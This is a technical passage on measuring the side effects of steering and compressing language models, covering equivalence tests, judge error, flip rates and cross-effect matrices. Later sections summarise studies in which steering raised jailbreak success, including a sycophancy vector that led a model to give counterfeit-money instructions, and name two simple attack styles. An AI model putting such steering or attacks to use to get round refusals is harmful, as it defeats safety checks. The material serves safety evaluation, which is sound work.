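
The correction makes false alarms less common, but it also makes real changes easier to miss. Ong and colleagues treat every effect that fails the test as zero. That is reasonable for mapping the main side effects, but a firm shouldn't use it to show that a behaviour is unaffected.

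### Showing that nothing important changed

A result of "no significant difference" may only mean that the test was too small. Kaplan's drift study included 35 harmful requests. In typical comparisons, the smallest change in refusal rate that this set could detect 80% of the time was 11 to 23 percentage points. A true change must be about 2.8 standard errors to be detected that often. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

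To show that a change is negligible, the firm needs an equivalence test. It chooses a margin, the largest change it is willing to ignore, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out an increase larger than the margin and one to rule out an equally large decrease. At the 5% level, both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies inside the margin. The firm has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise it could choose one just wide enough to contain them.

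In the earlier study, Kaplan set the margin at 0.3 points on the seven-point scale and got three kinds of result:

- Rounding a Qwen model's weights to four bits changed its average score by +0.01 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.12), which is equivalent to no change.
- On Chinese prompts alone, the change was −0.16 (−0.42 to +0.10). It was neither significantly different from zero nor equivalent to it, so the test was inconclusive.
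- A supposedly lossless way of speeding up a Llama model changed its score by −0.14 (−0.27 to −0.01), a significant difference but one small enough to be within the margin.

For rare failures, such as wrongful refusals, the firm may find none at all. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n randomly chosen prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the rule of three:

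upper limit ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The limit for 300 prompts is about 1%, or 990 of the 99,000 out-of-scope prompts a day. To lower the limit to about 10 failures a day, the firm would need to test roughly 30,000 prompts and find no failures. If it found one failure in 300, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%.

### When the judge is wrong

These calculations assume that the judge recognises every failure. Suppose it detects a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good answers. If the true failure rate is r, the judge will report

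sr + f(1 − r)

If the intervention doesn't change the share of failures the judge catches (s) or the share of good answers it wrongly flags (f), the reported change is (s − f) times the true change. False alarms then can't create a change where there is none, but the judge's errors make real changes look smaller. In Kaplan's drift study, the judge labelled 77% of known harmful medical answers as harmful and none of the correct ones. With that judge, a true rise of 10 percentage points would appear as 7.7. Finding no failures in 300 prompts would put the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 1.3%, instead of the 1% an error-free judge would give.

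A judge's bias doesn't cancel out in a comparison if the intervention changes the feature that triggers it. For example, if a judge prefers long answers and the intervention shortens them, quality will appear to fall even if the answers are just as good. Pope and colleagues concealed which version wrote each answer, which prevents the judge from knowingly favouring one version but doesn't prevent this problem.

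Random errors by the judge usually matter less. When the main judge in Kaplan's earlier study scored the same answers again, it gave the same score 86% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Judge noise made up only 8% of the variance in a paired comparison, so adding prompts would increase precision more than using a better judge would. A ceiling in the scale is harder to fix. The original Qwen model already had the top score on 68% of prompts, so the judge could not have recorded any improvement on those prompts.

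A second judge is a useful check on the first. Ong and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between judges from two model families. But two judges can share a bias, so people should label some answers as well. In the drift study, Kaplan's judge agreed with reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. That check was small, though. An AI assistant labelled all 60 replies, and a person labelled only 20 of them.

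### Training against side effects

KL can also serve as a training target. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, introduced KL-then-steer, which prepares a model so that later steering does less damage. At most training steps, the software builds a steering vector v from a randomly chosen concept, gives it a random strength, and applies it while the model reads ordinary questions x. It then adjusts a set of LoRA weights to reduce

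KL( steered model's probabilities on x ‖ original model's probabilities on x )

It applies no steering at the remaining steps, which helps the model keep its normal behaviour. During training, the model learns to answer ordinary questions almost as it did originally, despite the steering. Steering still affects its answers to jailbreak prompts, probably because these look different from the training questions.

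Stickland and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with a vector meant to make the model more cautious. They measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a judge scores out of 10. The unsteered model scored 6.53. Strong steering reduced the score to 4.67 without KL-then-steer training and 5.17 with it. At this strength, the training didn't change the success rate of either kind of attack they tried. With milder steering, the model scored 6.05 without the training and 6.43 with it.

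KL-then-steer reduced the side effects of steering, but other methods did as well or better. LoRA fine-tuning for harmlessness, without steering, also scored 6.43 on MT-Bench and left the model less vulnerable to both attacks than the milder KL-then-steer setting. A gate made from a separate safety classifier gave results similar to KL-then-steer without retraining the model.

*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses KL more simply, scaling the steering strength to keep the divergence within a set limit. Both approaches share KL's weaknesses, since a small divergence can still include a wrong digit. A method trained to reduce KL on ordinary questions can also be expected to have a low KL on similar ones. If the firm used such a method, it would have to look for side effects on prompts unlike those in training, especially near misses.

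## Testing performance on held-out tasks

The measures so far show how much a model's answers have changed, but not whether the model has become worse at arithmetic, programming or recalling facts. To test this, researchers give the original and changed models the same benchmark questions, which have known answers, and compare their scores. According to *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, many steering studies skip this test or run it in a way that underestimates the damage.

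### Which abilities to test

An intervention can damage one ability and spare another, so measuring its side effects requires several tests. In each of its test splits, *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) uses 500 MMLU questions to test knowledge, 100 GSM8K questions to test school mathematics, and 250 safe XSTest prompts to check for needless refusals. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), which compares compressed models with their originals, also covers coding, instruction following and tool calling, in which the model operates other software.

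Long conversations are easy to overlook because most benchmarks present one question at a time. The firm could put an unrelated conversation before some benchmark questions and give the same text to both versions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found in *The Illusion of Robustness* that even unmodified models tend to answer less consistently as the irrelevant text before a question gets longer.

The questions also need to be of suitable difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant text barely changed GPT-4.1's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but the model had answered only 3.8% correctly without that text, so its score couldn't fall much. Very easy questions aren't much more useful. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers.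 It was either right every time or wrong every time on 5,604 of them. Leaving these out nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the questions on which two compressed versions later differed from the original. The firm could save time this way too, but any loss will look larger on the shortened test, because the same number of errors is divided by fewer questions.

### When a task is no longer held out

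Engineers usually try several strengths and keep one that works well without doing much harm. Any task that influenced this choice is no longer held out, and its score will tend to be too favourable. Suppose ten strengths all lower accuracy by 1 point, and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will on average show a gain of about half a point, even though the strength that produced it lowers accuracy.

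*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) sometimes rejects the most effective steering strength because that strength did worse on checks for side effects. This is a sensible way to choose a strength, but the same checks then give a biased estimate of the damage. Similarly, *Genesis Steering* (2026) rules out any strength at which more than 10% of answers degenerate, so a rate below 10% on the same prompts results from the selection rule and is little evidence about the method.

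The firm could tune on half of each benchmark and report results on the other half. It should also keep at least one whole benchmark out of tuning, because the two halves of MMLU resemble each other more than either resembles a programming test.

The firm should then report the unmodified model's score, the changed model's score and the difference in percentage points, with an interval. "A 10% drop" is ambiguous, since it could mean a fall from 50% to 45% or to 40%. A very large drop may come from the software rather than the change to the model. When Kübler and colleagues tested a compressed Llama 3.3 70B, its score fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. A spot check with different software showed a much smaller loss, and they suspect a bug in the program that ran the model.

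### Averages that hide flips

Suppose that the original and the changed model each answer 1,000 questions:

| | Changed model right | Changed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 650 | 50 |
| Original wrong | 50 | 250 |

Both models score 70%, but 100 outcomes have flipped. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* introduced the share of such flips as a measure of change in compressed models. If b answers go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, out of N questions, then

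change in accuracy = (c − b) / N

flip rate = (b + c) / N

Here the change in accuracy is 0 and the flip rate is 10%. The paired test described earlier uses only the flips and measures whether more of them go one way than the other. With a split of 50 to 50, it correctly gives no evidence that the model got better or worse, but it can't show that the model stayed the same. The firm has to check that by comparing the flip rate with the flip rate between two runs of the original model.

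Kübler and colleagues measured both on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.4%.

| Version of the model | Change in accuracy (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, second run | +0.02 | 1.3% |
| Unchanged, different hardware | +0.14 | 2.7% |
| Compressed to 8-bit numbers (FP8) | +0.04 | 8.7% |
| 8-bit attention and stored context (KV-FP8) | −0.79 | 9.0% |
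| Weights compressed to 4 bits | −1.73 | 12.6% |

The two 8-bit versions have almost the same flip rate, but only the second is significantly less accurate. Kübler and colleagues conclude that the flip rate is a poor test of whether a model has got worse. That is right for a company that wants a cheaper model of equal quality, but the firm in the example wants the answers to out-of-scope prompts to stay as they were. For this firm, a flip rate of 8.7% against a noise floor of 1.3% is a substantial side effect, even if the gains and losses cancel out.

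The flip rate also determines how small a loss the benchmark can detect. If the true change is zero, Kübler and colleagues show that the standard error of the measured change is

√( flip rate / N )

With a flip rate of 10%, the standard error of the change in accuracy is 1 point for 1,000 questions and 3.2 points for 100. A test with 100 mathematics questions would therefore often miss a loss of less than about 9 points. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that benchmark comparisons of compressed and original models routinely use too few questions to detect small losses reliably.

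The formula can also change whether a published result counts as significant. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports that steering lowered a small model's MMLU score from 42.3% to 40.0% on 1,000 questions, and calls the fall non-significant because it is about one standard error. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives that standard error, about 2.2 points. If 10% of the answers changed between right and wrong, the paired standard error would be 1 point and the fall would be significant.

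When a model's answers vary from run to run, sampling only one answer per question exaggerates the flips. Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled 20 answers to each question on its own and 20 with irrelevant text in front of it, and compared the share that was correct. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, average accuracy did not change, but accuracy on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 4.3 points, and the worst-affected tenth of questions lost an average of 19.7 points. Both figures exclude the change that sampling noise alone would produce. This correction is especially important for the worst tenth, because selecting the questions with the largest losses also selects those whose accuracy fell most by chance.

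The lists of worst-affected questions for any two models overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. If the firm replaces its underlying model, it can't reuse the old model's list.

### A bias score that hid a side effect

Averages can also mislead when a test measures the target behaviour. Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, used steering to reduce social stereotypes. In models that had only been pretrained, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, but aggregate scores did not show this difference.

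An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model completes 100 sentences about people, and the bias score is the share of stereotyped completions among those that are either stereotyped or the opposite:

| | Stereotyped | Opposite | Unrelated | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 40 | 30 | 30 | 57% |
| Intended effect | 30 | 40 | 30 | 43% |
| Side effect | 40 | 53 | 7 | 43% |

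The score improves equally in the last two rows, but in the last row the model produces as many stereotypes as before. Publishing all three counts would show this.

Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning concentrates a model's activations in fewer directions, so a vector meant to change one behaviour also changes others. This possibility gives the firm a reason to repeat its tests after fine-tuning, even if the steering vector is the same.

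### How the loss grows with strength

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early study of how a model's ability depends on steering strength. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 SAE features related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a medical test, fell little at strengths between about −5 and 5. It fell steeply outside that range, and the model could become unusable at the extremes. The researchers were surprised that the same range held for all 29 features.

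They chose the range using those two tests, which partly explains why the loss inside it is small. They also estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, and acknowledge that the resulting noise could hide subtle effects. The steep losses are much too large for noise to explain.

Behaviour still changed inside the range that a firm relying on MMLU would have considered harmless. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration itself.

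Later studies have traced the trade-off in more detail. In one test in *Genesis Steering*, the aim was to make a model called Tülu 3 8B refuse, and the share of prompts it refused measured the effect. For one of the steering vectors, the results were:

| Strength | Refused | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | not given |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 98% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 1% |
| 8 | 100% | 28% |

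Nearly all the benefit had appeared by strength 4, while nearly all the damage occurred above strength 6. An engineer who chose the strength with the highest refusal rate could have ended up with a model that gave broken answers more than a quarter of the time.

A change to a model can show up in other measures before it affects accuracy. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, KL divergence rose steadily from 0.019 at strength 10 to 0.303 at strength 40. The share of questions the model answered correctly from memory stayed close to its original 31.6% up to strength 25, then fell to 29.8% at 30 and 28.2% at 40. The average probability of the correct option, which Fereidouni and colleagues report instead of accuracy, can also fall before any answer becomes wrong.

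They also plotted ability against toxicity over a range of strengths to compare methods at equal effect. On Gemma 3 4B, adding their neuron gates preserved substantially more MMLU performance at the same toxicity. On Qwen 3 1.7B, all the methods performed similarly over most of the range.

### Large losses at a default setting

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to SAE features. They used 14 requests and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and had the models reason before answering. An LLM judge rated coherence and the requested behaviour, each out of 5.

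| | 8B accuracy | 8B coherence | 8B behaviour | 70B accuracy | 70B coherence | 70B behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 64.1% | 4.6 | 2.8 | 85.5% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Request in the prompt | 66.2% | 4.6 | 3.0 | 86.9% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.2 | 3.3 | 73.4% | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Both | 52.9% | 2.5 | 3.9 | 79.0% | 4.4 | 3.3 |

In the paper's summary, performance drops from 66% with prompting to 46% with steering for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 87% to 73% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Compared with the unmodified models, steering lowers performance by 17.8 and 12.1 points, which is still a large loss.

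The averages again combine very different results. On the smaller model, accuracy was 60.8% when the requested style was concise, 32.2% for humorous and 24.7%, about chance level, for educational. Some of this loss may come from formatting errors, since Sprejer and colleagues counted any reply without a valid answer tag as wrong. They report that most such replies were incoherent, so these were usually real failures, though producing incoherent text is different from losing factual knowledge.

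The study used only the default strength, so a weaker setting might have done much less damage. The comparison with prompting is also uneven. On the larger model, prompting raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, compared with 0.48 for Auto Steer, so it would be expected to do little harm. The results are strong evidence against using this tool at its default setting, but weaker evidence about steering in general. However, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that strengthening refusal also lowered scores on several benchmarks, even for safe questions unrelated to refusal.

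### Benchmarks on which the gate stays closed

A gated intervention can pass all these tests without revealing anything about what it does when it acts. If the gate is fully closed on a prompt, the answer can't change, so

change on the benchmark = (share of prompts that fire) × (change on those prompts)

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes gated steering for AI agents and reports that performance on a set of general ability tasks was unaffected. The gate fired on only 2 of the 36 task runs. This is good evidence that the gate rarely fires on such tasks, but two firings are too few to show whether steering harms the agent's abilities.

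The choice of benchmark can determine whether a test detects a side effect. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* tests four settings that vary how readily its gate opens. On Llama 3.1 8B, the MMLU score was 61.6% without steering and at all four settings. At the loosest setting, however, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 60.3% on Natural Questions and from 48.7% to 43.6% on GSM8K. Natural Questions used the same instruction as the prompts that calibrated the gate, while MMLU and GSM8K each had their own format. The paper attributes the gate's ability to tell the datasets apart partly to these formats. The firm should phrase benchmark questions the way its users would, because the gate may stay closed for a question in an exam format but open for the same question in a chat.

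The firm should also report fired and unfired prompts separately. Suppose its gate fires on 20 of 1,000 exam questions, all of them about law, and the assistant then declines most of them:

| | Questions | Right before | Right after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate fired | 20 | 14 (70%) | 2 (10%) | −60 |
| Gate stayed closed | 980 | 686 (70%) | 686 (70%) | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 688 (68.8%) | −1.2 |

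The assistant has become nearly useless on the questions where the gate fired, even though its overall score fell by only 1.2 points. In the row for prompts where the gate did not fire, any flips beyond the noise floor would point to a software error.

Twenty questions are too few for a precise estimate, so the firm should add more that are likely to trigger the gate, such as the rest of MMLU's law questions. It could also hold the gate open for the whole benchmark to see how much the intervention can reduce the model's ability, although most of those questions would never trigger the gate in practice. For the prompts that do trigger it, the firm should count gains and losses separately. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) makes this distinction by labelling steered outcomes as "Rescue" or "Harm".

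A graded gate may never close completely, so the firm would have to group prompts by the gate's average value. When a gate checks every token, a prompt belongs in the fired group if the gate opened at any point in the answer. Long answers give the gate more chances to open, so the fired group will probably contain more questions that need long answers, which are often harder. The firm should therefore compare each group's score with the original model's score on the same questions, never with the other group's score.

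## Side effects of steering every answer

Global steering has no gate to turn it off for some prompts, so it can change the answer to any prompt, including all 99,000 of the firm's out-of-scope ones. It can change the model's behavior as well as lower its accuracy on benchmarks. Even a vector for thoroughness can affect how cautious, creative or safe a model is, and the vector's name is a poor guide to which of these will change.

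### Why one vector changes many behaviours

A model represents far more concepts than its activation vectors have entries, so the directions for those concepts can't all be at right angles to each other. When the software adds v with strength α, the activation also moves along any other direction u of length 1, by

α (v · u)

If the steering vector v is (1, 0) and the direction for an expert tone is (−0.6, 0.8), steering with a strength of 2 moves the activation by −1.2 along the expert direction, and the answer may sound less expert. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, suggest that this crowding of concepts, known as superposition, could explain the side effects of steering, but their experiments did not test this hypothesis.

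Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions overlap very little, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. Steering vectors can overlap much more because the examples used to build them differ in several ways at once. Thorough answers tend to be longer than brief ones and to contain more examples and caveats, so a vector that separates the two will also partly represent length, examples and caveats.

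Each layer after the point of steering computes its output from the altered activation and adds that output to it, so a change along one direction can produce changes along another. Two vectors can therefore affect each other's behaviours even if they are at right angles where they are added. The result also depends on the rest of the activation, so the same vector may affect a recipe and a poem differently.

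### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues measured these effects with a cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each behaviour they steered and a column for each behaviour they scored. Their 67 behaviours range from empathy and humour to writing tests for code and refusing risky requests. For each behaviour, they built a vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They kept a vector only if it reliably moved its target behaviour in the intended direction, which left 52 vectors for Gemma 3 4B, 52 for Gemma 3 12B and 47 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

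Testing only one kind of prompt can miss side effects that appear on others. A request for a recipe, for example, shows little about how a model calms an angry customer. Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing tasks, and borderline harmful requests.

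They ran each vector at five evenly spaced strengths, from negative ones that suppress the behaviour to positive ones that amplify it, and stayed within the range where the text remained coherent. With four answers per strength, each prompt had 20 answers, and each model produced about 128,000 in total. An LLM judge scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers then fitted a straight line through the scores:

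slope = Σ (α − ᾱ) s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

Here s is the score for the measured behaviour, α is the strength and ᾱ is the average strength. Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the expertise scores are 2.4, 2.3, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0. The slope is −0.1, so the expertise score falls by 0.1 for each unit increase in strength. The average slope over all 96 prompts goes in one cell of the matrix.

To compare vectors with different ranges, Ong and colleagues multiplied each slope by the width of its range. In the example, that gives −0.1 × 4, or −0.4 points, which is the difference between the strongest suppression and the strongest amplification. If the effect is linear, a firm that only amplifies a behaviour would see about half that difference.

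In 33% to 50% of the tested pairs, steering the first behaviour significantly changed the second, which amounts to 22 to 33 side effects per vector on average. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9. The largest side effect on that model came from steering towards explaining policies clearly, which raised initiative by 1.09 points. The method could typically detect only effects of at least 0.10 to 0.12 points, so the true number of side effects may be higher.

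The random-direction control described earlier makes it unlikely that these effects are general disturbances. The control covered only six combinations and one random seed, but even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength, random directions had about a thirtieth of the effect of the median significant coupling.

It is less certain that each score measures what its label suggests. When Ong and colleagues built the matrix separately from two halves of the prompts, the two versions agreed well, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the main behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher's and judge's rankings met the agreed standard for only four. The evidence that steering changes many behaviours is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular pair.

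### Long answers and short answers

One pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix on all three models. It runs from initiative, worked examples and step-by-step teaching to punchy copy and minimal answers. Many vectors with quite different names therefore change how much the model elaborates.

Two checks suggest that this isn't an artefact of a judge that gives long answers higher scores on everything. A model based on answer length alone explained at most 19% of the variation in the couplings. In answers from the unsteered models, the strongest pattern among the 67 scores explained no more than 10% of their variance, so the behaviours don't normally vary together to this extent.

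Comparing answer lengths before and after is an easy first test for a firm that uses global steering, but it would miss many side effects. About half of the significant couplings come mostly from something other than this pattern. On the two Gemma models, the pattern also accounts for less than half of the squared size of the effect on four core safety behaviours, so an intervention could make answers less safe without changing their length.

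### Why similarity can't predict the direction

Engineers often check a new vector by computing its cosine similarity with vectors for behaviours they want to protect. If the similarity is close to zero, they expect little interference. But cosine similarity is symmetric:

cos(v_A, v_B) = cos(v_B, v_A)

The effects of steering are often not symmetric. Ong and colleagues found that when two behaviours significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough, possibly because a thorough answer includes caveats, while an answer focused on uncertainty covers fewer points.

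No symmetric measure can predict both signs correctly for such a pair, because it gives one prediction for two opposite effects. The opposite signs are unlikely to be noise, since 39 of 39 pairs passed a stricter test on Gemma 3 4B, 89 of 90 on Gemma 3 12B and 46 of 53 on Qwen.

Asymmetry explains only part of the failure, since most mutually coupled pairs have the same sign. Plain cosine similarity still explained at most 19% of the variance in couplings for behaviours left out of the fitting, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. The best version also differed between models, so an engineer would need the finished matrix to know which to use.

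### Forecasting side effects from unsteered answers

Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast that treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It needs only the steering vector, 1,288 to 2,039 answers from the unsteered model, and the judge's scores for those answers.

The first part is a probe r for each behaviour, a direction in a later layer that best predicts the judge's score from the activations. The second is a matrix W that predicts the activations in the later layer from those in the layer where steering will take place. On Gemma 3 4B, these are layers 20 and 16. The forecast effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B is

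(W v_A) · r_B

W maps the steering vector to the later layer, and the probe measures how far the result points towards B. The forecast effect of steering A on B can therefore have the opposite sign to the effect of steering B on A. For example, let v_A and r_A be (1, 0), let v_B and r_B be (0, 1), and suppose W turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 1). Steering A then has a forecast effect of +0.5 on B, while steering B has a forecast effect of −0.5 on A. The cosine similarity of v_A and v_B is 0, which would suggest no effect in either direction.

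The researchers tested the forecast on behaviours whose side effects they had withheld, and included only affected behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. In the 10% of cases with the largest predicted effects, the predicted direction was correct 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

Cosine similarity was almost as good on this measure, at 66% to 75%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the largest effects probably follow the long-versus-short pattern, which a symmetric score like cosine similarity can partly capture. The forecast was better at ranking a vector's side effects from most negative to most positive. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The forecast also covers behaviours for which nobody has built a working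 steering vector.

The forecast is poor at finding the largest side effects: the top tenth of its predictions included only about a fifth of them. Simply listing the behaviours that other vectors had changed most worked better, since some behaviours change easily whatever the engineer steers. But that method requires measurements from many earlier vectors. A firm could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but a small predicted effect does not justify skipping a test.

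### Safety damage from harmless-seeming vectors

Siu and colleagues concentrated on safety. They applied five steering methods to three models, with the aim of suppressing refusal, reducing two kinds of hallucination or reducing two kinds of social bias. They then measured the effects on 18 datasets covering nine areas, including political views, moral judgement and flattery of the user. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

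√( (1/n) × Σ (score after − score before)² )

The sum covers the n datasets outside the steered area. Squaring the changes prevents gains and losses from cancelling out and gives large changes more weight. For example, changes of 0, 0 and 12 points average 4, but their entanglement is 6.9. Improvements also raise entanglement, so a high value doesn't by itself mean harm.

Social behaviours, such as agreeing uncritically with the user or prolonging a conversation, were the most vulnerable, with losses of up to 76%. Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case, so testing only reasoning would have revealed almost no side effects. Steering against hallucination moved political answers 28% to the left in one case and 25% to the right in another. These are the extremes among many combinations of model and method, but because the shifts went in opposite directions, a result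 from one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination. Replacing the filter with a gate like Lee and colleagues' lowered entanglement again, with a similar effect on the target. The gate did worse for bias, because the bias prompts resembled the ordinary prompts used for calibration and the gate opened too often. It also failed to protect Llama 3.1 8B, which became more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests when they steered it against answers that contradict the prompt.

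In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested how steering affects jailbreaks. They built vectors for nine traits, such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and applied them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then sent the models 100 harmful requests, either plainly worded or wrapped in one of two simple attacks. One attack is an instruction to start with a given sentence, and the other is an instruction to avoid apologies and words such as "cannot".

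Depending on the vector, steering raised the share of successful attacks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. With plainly worded requests, the change was usually less than 15 points. In one example, an unsteered Qwen model refused to explain how to make counterfeit money, even when the prompt told it to begin with a compliant sentence. With the sycophancy vector added, the model gave instructions.

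The side effects barely showed up in tests of general ability. For the three vectors that Li and colleagues checked on the largest Qwen model, MMLU scores changed by less than 2 points and trivia test scores didn't change.

### A disagreement over the refusal direction

Li and colleagues attribute the changes to overlap with the refusal direction. They built that direction from harmful and harmless prompts by the usual subtraction, and chose the version that best controlled refusal. They compared each steering vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with the change in attack success per unit of steering strength. With the dictated first sentence, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 on five of the six models. Attacks succeeded less often with vectors that pointed towards refusal and more often with vectors that pointed away from it.

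The exception was the smallest Qwen model, with a correlation of 0.15. Steering changed its attack success by only about 1.4 points on average in that test, so there was little change to predict. In the other two tests, the model's correlations were −0.82 and −0.94.

Ong and colleagues found no positive relation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and measured refusal. Similarity would be a useful safety check only if that relation were positive. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 on the three models. The highest upper limit of the 95% intervals was +0.19, which rules out even a moderate positive relation on their prompts.

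Different models can't be the whole explanation, because both groups tested Qwen 2.5 7B:

| | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors on Qwen 2.5 7B | 9, for traits such as sycophancy | 46, for everyday assistant behaviours |
| Prompts | 100 harmful requests, plain or with an attack | 96 prompts, 16 of them borderline harmful |
| Outcome | Share of requests that got a harmful answer | Average score for strict refusal |
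| Correlation with similarity to refusal | −0.92 with attack success | −0.11 with refusal |

The prompts and outcomes probably matter most. Few people would expect a model to refuse to book a flight or describe an astronaut's cabin. If steering changed refusal only on the 16 borderline prompts, the average over all 96 would change by only a sixth as much, and noise could more easily hide it. The refusal score also rises when an answer contains heavy caveats, so a vector that makes answers longer could raise the score by adding caveats, even if the model still gives dangerous details. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test resistance to jailbreaks.

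The choice of vectors may contribute too. Although there are only nine, a correlation of −0.92 is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval would run from about −0.98 to −0.66 if the vectors were independent. A more serious concern is that the vectors fall into two groups, one pointing towards refusal and one away from it. This contrast makes a correlation easy to see, but the correlation may be much weaker among everyday behaviours that lie closer to the middle. Running the jailbreak tests with the 46 vectors from the larger study would help settle the question.

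Li and colleagues also provide evidence that overlap with the refusal direction causes only part of the change in attack success. When they subtracted the part of each steering vector that lay along that direction, the change typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the part they removed.

Based on the two studies, a firm should run extra jailbreak tests on any vector that points clearly away from the refusal direction, but it should not assume a vector is safe just because its similarity to that direction is near zero.

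### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Even when engineers know which behaviour to prevent, subtracting its direction from the steering vector can fail to prevent it. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained a Qwen model on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After training, the model never or almost never showed either behaviour. But when the researchers steered it towards the rubber-duck style, up to 70% of its answers to questions about friendship discouraged it. After they removed the direction for discouraging friendship from the vector, up to 60% still did. For the other two characters, the rate of the unwanted behaviour went from 60% to 70% and from 90% to 80%. These are the highest rates across many layers and steering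 strengths, so the small differences mean little, but the unwanted behaviour clearly persisted.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, propose learning which part to remove. They call the method Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering and abbreviate it to CAST, although it has nothing to do with the gated method of that name. It searches for a direction r of length 1 and subtracts the part of v that lies along it:

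ṽ = v − (r · v) r

It then rescales the result to the length of v. If v is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the subtraction leaves (0, 4), and rescaling gives (0, 5). The software searches for the r that best restores refusals of harmful requests, under two limits. On prompts about the target behaviour, the new vector must produce nearly the same probabilities as the old one, measured by KL divergence. On harmless prompts, it must not make words typical of a refusal, such as "cannot", more likely than they are without steering. The software gives a limit more weight while the vector violates it and less once the vector meets it.

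Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the three vectors and seven test conditions.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vectors | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

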